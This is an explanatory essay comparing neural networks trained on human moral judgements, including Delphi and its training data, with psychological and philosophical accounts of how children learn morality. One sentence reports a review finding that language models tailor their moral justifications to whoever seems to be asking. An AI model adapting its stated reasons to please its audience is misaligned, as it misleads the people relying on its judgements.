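# Training neural networks on moral intuitions compared with human moral learning

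## What are moral intuitions, and what is it to train a network on them?

One way to build a machine that behaves ethically is to collect a large number of human moral judgements and train a neural network on them. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers. People also learn much of their morality from examples, long before anyone teaches them a moral theory, so the method seems to copy a process that already works. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how well it copies that process and whether its faults matter.

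Most of the judgements in question are moral intuitions, which are moral judgements that come quickly, without conscious reasoning from principles. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, adds that an intuition comes with a feeling of good or bad, and that the person has no sense of having looked for evidence or drawn a conclusion. In moral reasoning, by contrast, the person is aware of taking at least some of the steps.

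*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) gives an everyday case from the internet forum Reddit. A householder sees a salesperson at the door in an insurance company's uniform, holding flyers, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes the door. The householder thinks this saved them both time, but a friend calls it rude. Many readers will already have a verdict, and will look for reasons only if someone asks. Seven members of the forum voted, and all seven judged that the salesperson was in the wrong.

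Haidt proposes that intuitions usually cause moral judgements, and that people come up with reasons afterwards to justify them. Some of his evidence comes from interviews in which he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's own dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still called the acts wrong, and how much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact. The model describes how people judge, not how they should. Haidt cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy, and a network that copied human intuitions perfectly would copy those mistakes too.

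In the same paper, Haidt lists features that psychologists attribute to intuition and to reasoning. Reasoning manipulates symbols, and in principle any organism or machine that follows rules could do it. Intuition matches patterns, handles many things in parallel, and depends on the brain and body that house it. Neural networks also match patterns in parallel, but intuition's dependence on a brain and body implies that the part of moral judgement engineers want to copy cannot be transferred to a machine. The list summarises theories of the human mind from before 2001, so it is not evidence about machines.

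### Principles or examples

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines that make moral decisions well. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish it from computer ethics by its focus on what machines do rather than what people do with computers. The field has been small for most of its history. When Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched for working systems or designs detailed enough to build, they found 48.

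The usual way of sorting such systems goes back to *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). A top-down approach gives a machine explicit moral principles to apply. A bottom-up approach teaches one ethics from examples or experience, without giving it principles. A hybrid approach combines learned judgements with explicit principles.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe a top-down system whose designers gave it a ranked list of principles, including "do no harm" and "do not damage property". It compares the available actions and picks the one whose violations are least serious under the ranking. The system cannot tell for itself which actions violate which principles, so that information has to come from outside it. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, discusses older worries about such systems. He points to Isaac Asimov's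 stories, in which three simple laws for robots keep breaking down, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. He also notes that a machine told to produce the greatest good for the greatest number would need extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology before it could begin the calculation.

As an example of the bottom-up approach, Charisi and colleagues cite a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that learned from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other. Whole numbers represented how far each action involved such things as harm, benefit and respect for a person's autonomy. From these pairs, the program worked out a general rule for preferring one action to another. A bottom-up system can therefore end up with a principle, provided it learns the principle rather than having it programmed in.

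Allen and colleagues thought that imitating child development might be the most practicable route to machine ethics, but they questioned how reliable it would be for machines, given how unreliably upbringing produces moral humans. In 2009, Wallach considered the learning algorithms of the day far short of the learning seen in very young children. He was writing before large language models, and his assessment of the technology is now more dated than his description of the approaches.

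### One step of training

The textbook account of learning from labelled examples, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out for simple text classifiers, needs only a little arithmetic. A training set is a list of inputs, each paired with the answer that people have marked as correct. The program turns each input into numbers called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. That gives a score, z. With two features,

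$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

The score can be any number, so the program squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with a function called the sigmoid, and treats the result as a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the task is to label acts as wrong or not wrong, and the two features are "causes harm" and "breaks a promise", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first training example is an act that does both, and people have labelled it "wrong", which counts as 1. The weights and the bias start at 0, so the score is 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the program gives "wrong" and "not wrong" equal probability.

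The error is the probability minus the label: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. To reduce it, the training procedure (gradient descent) changes each number in the direction that would have made the answer better. For this kind of classifier the rule is

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{error} \times \text{feature}$$

and the bias follows the same rule with the feature set to 1. The learning rate controls the size of the step. With a rate of 1, each weight becomes 0 − 1 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and so does the bias. Run the same act through again and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.82. (A rate of 1 is large, and makes the sums easy. Slides from a course at Bryn Mawr work through the same kind of step on a film review with a rate of 0.1.) A second pass over the same example would raise the probability to about 0.89, a smaller gain,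 because a smaller error produces a smaller correction.

That one example has also changed the program's answers on acts it has never met:

| Act | Probability of "wrong" before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm and breaks a promise | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Causes harm only | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Breaks a promise only | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the program mistakenly rates an act that harms nobody and breaks no promise as probably wrong, because it has been trained only on wrong acts and the bias rose along with the weights. One example of such an act labeled "not wrong" would lower the bias to about −0.12 and the probability that such acts are wrong to 0.47. Training consists of many corrections like these.

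Every number above would stay the same if the two features were "contains the word awful" and "contains the word overpriced", and the label were "bad review". All the moral content is in the labels and the choice of features, and in this example a person supplied both.

Larger networks remove one of those two human contributions, the choice of features. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a stack of such classifiers, in which the outputs of one layer become the features of the next. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, and the middle layers learn features that help predict the labels. The network starts from the words describing an act, so nobody has to tell it that the act causes harm. Delphi, a system that gives verdicts on everyday conduct, is the best-known attempt to do this for morality.

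The labels still come from people, but they are messier than a 0 or a 1. The SCRUPLES collection holds 32,766 stories like the one about the salesperson, with 626,714 judgements from forum members, typically about eight to a story. In a sample, 54.4% of the judgements blamed the other party, 29.8% blamed the person telling the story, and the rest blamed everybody, blamed nobody or asked for more information. Lourie and colleagues therefore train networks to predict how the votes will split. They also point out that a probability of 0.5 can mean either that the network cannot tell what people will think or that it confidently predicts an even split. The 0.5 at the start of the worked example meant the first. A person who finds a case hard is usually in neither position, because the difficulty is in the case itself and has little to do with guessing how others would vote.

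### Pre-training, post-training and new cases

A large language model goes through this kind of training twice, on different material. In pre-training it learns to predict large amounts of text, one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin treat this as classification too, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible label and the word that came next in the text as the correct one. Because the labels come from the text itself, nobody has to add them by hand, and the training set can include a sizeable share of everything people have written. Post-training then adjusts the same weights towards wanted behaviour. For example, people may write model answers for the network to imitate, or compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable.

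Moral judgements come in at both stages. Ordinary text is full of praise, blame, gossip, advice and sermons, and a network that predicts it well has to predict those too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research that looked inside models for what they had learned from this. Moral foundations are basic moral concerns, such as care and fairness, proposed by a psychological theory. Researchers could detect these concerns in a model's internal activity using a weighted sum much like the one above, even though nobody had given the model explicit moral labels. The review also lists reasons for caution. For example, a model's verdicts on particular cases do not always match the principles it endorses, and it tends to fit its justifications to whoever seems to be asking.

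Language models also don't fit neatly into the old classification. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) notes that until recently most people in the field expected machines to gain moral understanding from a programmed theory, from learning values from people's choices, or from some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. A pre-trained model is bottom-up in that no engineer encoded a theory in it, but its training text includes many written moral principles, such as the Ten Commandments and much of Kant's writing. When developers write their own principles and use them in post-training, the result is a hybrid.

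The test of any training is generalisation, or how a learner responds to cases it was not trained on. Engineers measure it by holding back some examples. Lourie and colleagues trained on 27,766 of their stories and kept two sets of 2,500 for checking. This shows how a network does on more stories from the same forum, which is a weaker test than a kind of situation the forum never discussed. The two-feature program shows how generalisation can fail. Suppose one person breaks a promise to meet a friend because a neighbour has collapsed and needs driving to hospital, and another breaks the same promise out of laziness. Both acts have the features (0, 1), so the program gives both 0.73, and no further training could separate them. A bigger network can build more features, but which ones it builds depends on the training examples. The philosopher John McDowell argued that no statable rule keeps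 even people's moral judgements consistent, which suggests that the problem is more than a shortage of features.

### Two ways a difference could matter

The arithmetic above differs in many ways from how a child learns not to hit her brother. Whether any of these differences matters depends on what one wants to know, and people who argue about machine ethics often ask different questions. The competence question is whether the learner will judge and act rightly in new cases. The agency question is whether the learner's behaviour counts as moral behaviour, done for moral reasons.

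Suppose a hospital patient has asked the staff not to tell his daughter that he has cancer, and she telephones to ask how he is. A network trained on many thousands of such calls answers, kindly declines to tell her, and does as well as the hospital's best nurse on every awkward variation anyone can devise. As far as testing can show, the network is competent. It may still be doubtful whether it kept the secret out of respect for the patient's wishes, or from any motive at all. Now suppose a new nurse answers instead, one who is fond of the patient and believes that families should be told the truth. This nurse tells the daughter everything, acting for moral reasons but making the wrong choice.

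Allen and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whether machines can be moral agents. They see the engineering task as getting machines to act *as if* they were, and they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. Their reason is practical. A machine that causes harm unknowingly may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but the person it hurts is harmed all the same. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen call their goal "functional morality", meaning that the machine monitors the harms it might do and the duties it might miss, and adjusts its behavior accordingly.

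Several current authors use "moral competence" in different senses. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is close to the competence question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows a newer usage, in which producing acceptable answers is only "moral performance" and competence requires producing them for morally appropriate reasons. This makes part of the agency question a matter of definition. The motive is sensible, since a model that only imitates moral reasoning may fail when the cases change, and its reasons are then evidence about its future answers. But the definition makes it harder to ask whether a machine could be reliable without having moral reasons at all. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, keep the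 issues separate. They first ask what a system can be observed to do, then look for separate evidence for each claim about the capacities behind it.

If the question is about competence, a difference in how children and networks learn matters only if it affects what they later do, and anyone who claims it will should be able to say in what sort of case. If the question is about agency, the difference could matter even when the behaviour is identical, because the reasons behind an act may depend on how the agent came to have them.

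The questions of competence and moral agency are partly connected. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote a definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, which says a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases. The last condition partly concerns competence, so a machine that got the easiest cases wrong would be neither competent nor a moral agent by this definition. But a perfect record on the telephone would not show that the network had ever deliberated about what it ought to do.

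## How do people learn to behave morally?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of morality children have from birth, how much they work out for themselves and how much they get from other people, so there is no agreed account of human moral learning to compare with a network's training. The word "learning" also needs care because it implies success. If a boy picks up his family's contempt for their neighbors, experience has changed him, but few people would say that he had learned something about morality.

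### Six marks of moral learning

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, proposes a standard of success for moral learning that does not depend on which moral theory is true. He bases it on six features of moral judgement that defenders of rival theories accept when they argue. Moral judgement is impartial, so it does not favour the judge's own interests or side. It is general, covering kinds of case, not just the one at hand. It is consistent, treating like cases alike. It is independent of special authority, so an act is not wrong merely because a parent or a priest forbids it. It guides thought and action, and moves people for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. It also concerns harm and benefit to anyone the act affects.

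Science shares the first five marks. A physicist, for example, has to treat similar evidence the same way and cannot win an argument by appealing to rank. Only the concern with harm and benefit is specific to morality. Scientists may care a great deal about the harm a discovery could do, but that harm is not evidence that the discovery is false.

A person could meet all six marks and still be wrong about whether fish count among those an act affects. The marks are also not entirely neutral, since someone who believes acts are wrong because God forbids them will object to the one about authority. Still, they give a rough way to tell moral learning from absorbing local custom. Most of them describe the content of a judgement and so concern competence, but the requirement that a judgement motivate people for its own sake also concerns agency.

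### General abilities, inborn morality or culture

Railton claims that children can come to meet these marks without any special moral faculty, using the same abilities with which they learn about objects and causes. He starts with rats, which build a map of a maze in their brains as they explore it. Part of that map does not depend on where the rat is. While the rat rests, the map becomes active again, and the activity traces routes the rat has never taken, including short cuts. The rat has learned the layout of the maze and can use it to plan.

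An infant is surrounded by other people and depends on them for nearly everything, so she has good reason to learn how they behave. An adult's actions depend on what that adult wants and believes, so the child has to represent the adult's point of view rather than rely on her own. Even a child who benefits from an adult's favouritism does well to notice it, because the adult's favourite can change. A good predictive model of people therefore has to correct for the child's own interests, cover many cases and treat similar people similarly. It also has to represent harm as the person harmed experiences it, since that experience explains the person's behaviour.

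Railton recognizes a gap in this argument, since somebody can predict people very well without caring about them, as a good con artist does. He therefore looks to research on empathy for separate evidence that children are concerned for others. At about nine or ten months, infants who see someone in distress begin to attend more to that person and less to their own upset. At 12 to 16 months, they try to find out what is wrong, and they help without any reward. If they helped only to stop their own discomfort, this would not meet his standard, and Kant dismissed sympathy as a moral motive for much that reason. Railton sides with David Hume, who argued that relieving another person's pain satisfies us only because we already wanted the pain to stop. This is a good reply to the claim that all helping is selfish, but it does not establish what motivates a one-year-old to help.

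Nativists think that evolution supplied more of this directly. Some propose an inborn "moral grammar", analogous to an inborn capacity for language, and others propose inborn categories such as fairness and cheating. Railton answers with a point from Hume, that a rule is useless to someone who can't tell when it applies. An inborn rule against harming people would not help an infant who could not yet tell harm from help, or an accident from an attack. The infant has to learn those distinctions from experience, which leaves less for an inborn rule to explain. This argument shows that general learning is necessary, but not that it is enough. A nativist could accept all of it and still think that children start with some inborn tendency toward moral behavior.

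Heyes (2019) argues in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that this debate leaves out a third possibility. Besides nature (genetic inheritance) and nurture (what children learn from their own experience of the world), there is culture, by which she means information that people inherit from one another. Her example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil it until it is safe to eat. A child would almost certainly die before discovering the method by trial and error.

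Heyes applies this to morality by distinguishing learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A girl who sees that a boy cries when someone pushes him has learned something about people. If she sees her grandmother recoil at a lie, and comes to recoil at lies herself, she has learned from her grandmother and taken on some of her morality. Adults "leak" their values in this way through their faces, tone and choice of words, without having to give a lesson. If children get much of their morality this way, then groups can pass on, alter and discard moral beliefs as they do recipes, and a morality could become effective over many generations without any genetic change.

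Heyes writes that she reviewed the research to find out whether morality is a "gadget", her word for a mental tool that culture builds out of inherited parts, and could not tell. One reason is that researchers seldom separate learning about people from learning from them. This is a difficulty for Railton too, since much of his evidence fits either kind of learning.

### What infants and children do

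In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported what looked like a moral preference in infants between six and ten months old. As Heyes describes the experiment, the infants watched a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a slope. Twice it got halfway up and slid back. On the third try, in some trials, a yellow triangle came up against the circle and the two moved to the top. In others, a blue square met it and the two went down to the bottom. The experimenters then offered the infants a choice between the triangle and the square. All 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the triangle, the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

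The result became one of the main supports for the view that morality is inborn, and Heyes counts more than 1,200 citations of it. Five years later, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out a flaw. The circle bounced when it reached the top, which infants may enjoy, and the hinderer's scenes included an unpleasant-looking collision. The infants may have liked the shape that went with the bounce. Other laboratories also had trouble reproducing the effect, which had appeared in only 37% of their experiments by 2018, according to a review that Heyes cites.

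Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then ran the test in 37 laboratories on five continents, following a preregistered plan. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and had usable data from 567. Of the infants who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. Other infants saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up, which was also within the range of chance.

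The hill experiment now provides little evidence that young infants prefer helpers, though they may have a weak preference or develop one later. When Railton wrote in 2017 that infants reliably choose helpers, he was relying on a result that has not held up. This weakens his position less than the nativist one, because his does not require infants to have morality at six months.

Heyes objects more generally that psychologists treat early appearance as a sign that a trait is inborn. Infants learn fast, and by eight months they can pick out words in a stream of speech from how often one sound follows another. Contagious crying, in which one newborn cries on hearing another, shows how the inference goes wrong. If it were an inborn response to other people's suffering, other babies' cries should trigger it most strongly. But in a 1971 study, newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries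 than at another newborn's, and least at the cries of a six-month-old. Heyes suggests that babies learn to link the sound of crying with distress because they hear themselves cry when they are upset.

The evidence from older children is better. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues studied whether children distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not eating ice cream with one's fingers. They asked children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked nursery-school children such questions about ten pictured offences. The children rated moral offences as more serious than breaches of convention and more deserving of punishment, and were more likely to say that moral offences would still be wrong without a rule.

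Railton reports that researchers have found the same distinction in many cultures, usually by the age of three or four, and that children of that age resist hurting someone even when an adult makes a new rule that requires it. He thinks parents are unlikely to reward children for drawing the distinction, so he concludes that children arrive at it themselves. The difference between learning about and learning from matters here, because a father who shouts in alarm at a bite and only sighs at sticky fingers shows his daughter which is worse, and neither of them may notice. Adults do not draw the line at harm everywhere. Most of the Americans and Brazilians in Haidt's interviews called harmless acts wrong.

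Some children seem to go beyond the moral views of the people around them. From about the age of six, a few children in meat-eating families refuse meat. Railton notes that these children cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. They cannot simply be copying their parents, although they may have got the idea from a book or a friend.

The best-known account of how moral thinking develops is Lawrence Kohlberg's, and he built it on older children's explanations. He told them stories with no comfortable answer. In the most famous, a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife, the druggist will not lower the price, and Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg was less interested in whether a child approved than in the reasons the child gave, and he sorted the reasons into six stages:

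| Level | Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | It obeys authority and avoids punishment |
| | 2 | It serves one's interests, or is a fair exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | It is what a good person would do in others' eyes |
| | 4 | It upholds law and social order |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects rights and agreements that laws ought to serve |
| | 6 | It follows universal principles |

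Kohlberg and his colleagues followed 58 boys for 20 years and interviewed them every three or four years. No boy skipped a stage of moral reasoning, and few moved back to an earlier one. This is strong evidence that people's explanations of their moral judgments change in a regular order. Carol Gilligan objected that a scale built on interviews with boys ranked talk of justice above talk of care, and so undervalued women's moral thinking. Later reviews found little difference between male and female scores, but the scale could still undervalue care.

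The more damaging criticism here is that Kohlberg measured what reasons people can give when asked. If Haidt is right that reasons usually come after the judgement, the stages describe how people get better at justifying their judgements, and the judgements themselves may develop on a different schedule. The nursery-school results support this criticism. On Kohlberg's account, young children think an act is wrong because it is punished, but three- and four-year-olds already say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. Railton mentions a similar lag in another area, where children's behaviour shows that they understand someone else's false belief months or years before they can answer questions about it.

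### Habits, models and the footbridge

If intuitions produce most moral judgments, it matters how people acquire them and when they can rely on them. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) approaches these questions using computer science's distinction between model-free and model-based learning. In model-free learning, a creature repeats actions that have brought reward. In model-based learning, it predicts the outcome of each action and chooses the one whose outcome it wants.

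A rat leaves a red room by the right-hand door and finds cheese. The next time it is in the red room, a model-free rat feels an urge to turn right. It has no idea that there is cheese next door; turning right just feels good. A simple version of the rule is

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + \text{learning rate} \times (\text{reward} - \text{old value})$$

The rule has the same form as the corrections in classifier training, because in both the gap between what the learner expected and what it got drives the change. Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the value of pressing starts at 0. The value rises to 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. If the rat then eats until it wants no more and returns to the lever, the value of pressing is still 0.875, so the rat presses for food it does not want. Each press that brings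 nothing worth having halves the value, first to about 0.44 and then to about 0.22, so the habit slowly fades.

A model-based rat would know that the lever produces food and, since it does not want food, would stop pressing at once. In experiments, real rats have kept pressing after heavy training, as the model-free rule predicts, though rats also show signs of planning in other tests. People have both systems. Railton gives the example of going down to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb and flipping the switch out of habit on the way.

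Neither kind of learning is better in general. Planning takes memory and effort, and each step is a chance to make a mistake. Habits take little effort and work well as long as the world doesn't change. Greene concludes that a trustworthy intuition needs both good data, meaning cases that represent the ones the learner will have to judge, and good training, meaning feedback that rewards what she ought to value. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean has bad data for ice fishing in Manitoba, and a teacher who praised her for catching the wrong fish would be giving her bad training.

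Greene thinks bad data explains why people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, you can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve. In Footbridge, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people disapprove, though the numbers are the same. Following the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, Greene suggests that the aversion to pushing is largely model-free, meaning that people learned it from the results of past pushing, which has nearly always led to injury, tears or punishment. That experience is a poor guide to Footbridge, where the push is stipulated to have the best possible result, but the aversion persists.

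Greene thinks people's moral intuitions are badly trained for disputes between groups. Affective learning teaches people to get on with those around them, who reward loyalty to the group's views on abortion, punishment or outsiders. So he trusts intuition to keep people from lying, stealing or hitting, but trusts it much less in public controversies, where he would rather people reasoned explicitly about consequences. Opposing intuitions about the same question cannot all be right, but it doesn't follow that explicit reasoning would do better, and Greene accepts that planners also make mistakes.

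Railton doubts that the reaction to Footbridge is a leftover habit. Habits fade when they are no longer rewarded, but philosophers who have thought about the case for decades still feel that something is wrong with pushing. He invented more cases and presented them to students in his introductory ethics classes. In Wave, you wave five workers off the track, but a sixth man sees you, steps onto it and dies. In Beckon, you beckon to a large man, who walks onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. In Bus, you push a large man into a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus. He also asked the students whether they would trust a friend more, less or the same if the friend had done each of these things.

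| Case | Should do it | Would trust the friend less | Would trust the friend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 18% | 26% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 78% | 0% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% |
| Beckon | 42% | 79% | 0% |
| Bus | 70% | 20% | 41% |

Wave and Beckon call for nearly the same harmless gesture, so an aversion to violent movements cannot explain why the answers differ. In Bus the movement is violent, yet most students approve. Railton proposes that the students' intuitions came from a fairly good mental model, which they used to quickly simulate the whole situation, including what sort of person would do such a thing. Someone who could lure a trusting man to his death seems dangerous to have around, while pushing the man in Bus looks like a desperate attempt to defend the group.

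These polls were informal, with 33 to 45 respondents per question. The students saw one another's answers on a screen, and the cases differ in many ways at once. Railton says the polls are no substitute for experiments. He also cites published studies in which people who favoured pushing the man off the footbridge scored higher on a psychopathy scale, so the students' distrust may have some basis. Still, an act can be right even if the people most willing to do it are untrustworthy, and by the end of one term 56% of his students said they should push.

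Greene concedes that some moral intuitions may well come from models, but he says that if the models are unconscious, people cannot adjust them when circumstances change, just as speakers would go on hearing new sentences as mistakes if the grammar of their language suddenly changed. Railton grants that learning is only as good as the sample of experience a person has had. By about the age of six, children have absorbed their society's implicit biases, and children from a despised group often absorb the bias against their own group. Greene says his remaining disagreement with Railton is largely one of emphasis. Both think an intuition is about as reliable as the experience behind it, but they disagree about how often life supplies the right experience.

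### Inferring whose welfare counts

So far nobody has said exactly what a child would have to compute. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, try to, for one part of morality: how much weight to give to different people's interests. A child sees her mother lend money to a cousin, walk past a beggar, or give up a seat on the bus. The child will meet people and situations her mother never met, so copying these acts will not get her far. She needs to work out the principles behind them. (McDowell, too, describes a teacher who gives a few examples and relies on the pupil to carry on.)

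The model assumes that people weigh six considerations. They may care about themselves, their kin, members of their group, everybody, people with whom they exchange favours, and people who belong to a wider circle of cooperators. Each consideration has a weight, and together the weights make up what the authors call a moral theory. How much person *i* cares about person *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

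Here $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if the relationship *p* holds between the two people and 0 if it does not, and $w_i^p$ is the weight that *i* gives to that relationship. The term $\phi_{ij}$ stands for any personal attachment that the principles do not cover. The value that *i* puts on an outcome is then

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

where $R$ is the welfare that each person gets, and $\gamma_i$, which equals 1 minus the weight on self, says how much others count.

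Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her group and 0.1 to everybody. She can give up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10. If the other person is her cousin, who is both kin and a member of her group, the cousin's weight is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. Helping is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she will probably help. For a stranger from another group the weight is only 0.1, so helping is worth −1.5 and she will almost certainly refuse.

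The child sees only the choices, and has to reason backwards to the weights. Bayes' rule tells her how:

$$P(\text{weights} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid \text{weights}) \times P(\text{weights})$$

The child judges how believable a set of weights is by how well it predicts what people did and how believable it was to begin with. Suppose she considers only two possibilities, which she thinks equally likely at first. Either Ana is partial and has the weights above, or she is impartial and gives 0.5 to herself and 0.5 to everybody. Seeing Ana help her cousin, however many times, teaches the child nothing, because Ana would value helping at 0.5 in either case. Then the child sees Ana refuse to help a stranger. The model allows for people sometimes choosing against their values. With the setting that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use in their simulations, an impartial Ana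 would refuse about 8% of the time and a partial one nearly always, so the child should now be about 93% confident that Ana is partial.

The learner also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, so she can learn something about the rest by watching some of them. For example, she can predict how Ana will treat a new relative without having seen the two together.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave a simulated learner 500, 1,000 or 2,000 observations of moral choices in an artificial society of 20 people in two groups. Most of the observations were of the learner's own kin and group. After 500, it already had a good idea of how its own side weighed moral considerations, but it remained unsure about the other group and was slower to work out who was exchanging favours with whom. The researchers call these data sparse, which is fair given how many different choices people could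 face, but 500 moral choices is still a lot. The learner also knows from the start who is related to whom, which groups people belong to, how much each outcome is worth to everyone, and which kinds of relationship might matter. A real child has to find out most of this, and the researchers did not compare the learner with actual children. Heyes notes that modelling can show how morality might be learned, but that finding out how it is learned also requires observing children in their daily lives.

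The model has two further steps to explain how a learner goes from knowing what others value to valuing it herself. In the first, external alignment, she shifts her weights towards those of the people she cares about, starting with a parent. As she takes on the parent's weights, she comes to care about more people, and then moves a little towards their weights too. On its own, this step is hard to reconcile with Railton's requirement that moral judgement be independent of authority, since the learner adopts values because of whose they are. It also cannot produce values that nobody around her already holds.

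In the second step, internal alignment, a learner who loves someone her principles tell her to disregard adjusts the principles until they fit the love. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows up believing that Black people do not count, becomes attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and changes his view to include him. In the simulations, each generation learned from the one before it, and everybody started out caring mainly about kin and group. When a quarter of the people in each generation formed a new attachment to somebody picked at random, impartial principles became dominant within three generations. When they formed attachments mostly to the people they ran into, who tended to be from their own group, the change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, the weights hardly changed. Internal alignment can also reduce concern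 for others, since a learner who comes to hate one member of a group may care less about all of them. The researchers set the attachments by hand, so the simulations do not explain why anyone comes to love or hate another person.

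## What do networks learn from examples of moral judgement?

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021. It learned from 1.7 million judgements and, unlike the simulated child of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, had no list of the considerations that people might weigh. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains how the researchers built it.

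Visitors to Delphi's website typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a verdict of a few words. It labelled "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. It could also answer yes or no to a moral claim, or compare two acts.

### The Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues describe their training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as a moral textbook for machines. They assembled it from five earlier collections, which *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examines in a critical response to the project. SCRUPLES supplied pairs of acts from which people had picked the less ethical one. Social-Chem-101 contains rules of thumb, each with an action and a judgement on it. Moral Stories contains short stories that paid workers wrote around a moral and an immoral action. ETHICS contains clear-cut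 scenarios that workers labelled under one of five approaches, such as justice or utilitarianism (the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being). The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts, with notes on whether each one is offensive and to whom.

All five collections took some or all of their text from Reddit, and three relied heavily or entirely on the forum "Am I the Asshole", whose members voted on the householder and the salesperson. Most of the people who supplied the judgements worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the collections that include details about these workers, the workers were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States.

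According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), Jiang and colleagues combined the material by using templates to rewrite every item as a question and answer, adding logically paired versions of the yes-or-no claims, and joining actions to contexts to make new questions. The total of 1.7 million therefore probably includes many rewordings of the same human judgement.

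Delphi already knew a lot of language when this training began. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, a network that specialised in common-sense questions, which was in turn a version of T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion weights. They then adjusted the weights so that the human answer to each description became more probable. Talat and colleagues wrote before the details of the training were public, and they assume the usual objective, which is to make this sum as large as possible:

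$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is the *n*th description, $j_n$ is the judgement people gave, and $p(j_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability the network gives to that judgement. A network that was always certain of the human answer would score 0, the maximum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative. Giving the human answer a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 0.11, a probability of 0.5 lowers it by 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 lowers it by 4.61, so confident mistakes lower the score by far the most. With only two possible labels and a simple classifier, increasing this sum gives the same update rule as in the example about harm and broken promises.

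A network trained on moral judgements is scored only on how well it predicts what the annotators wrote. Talat and colleagues conclude that a network that predicted their judgements accurately would give roughly the same verdicts as a poll of those annotators, and that nobody should expect more of it.

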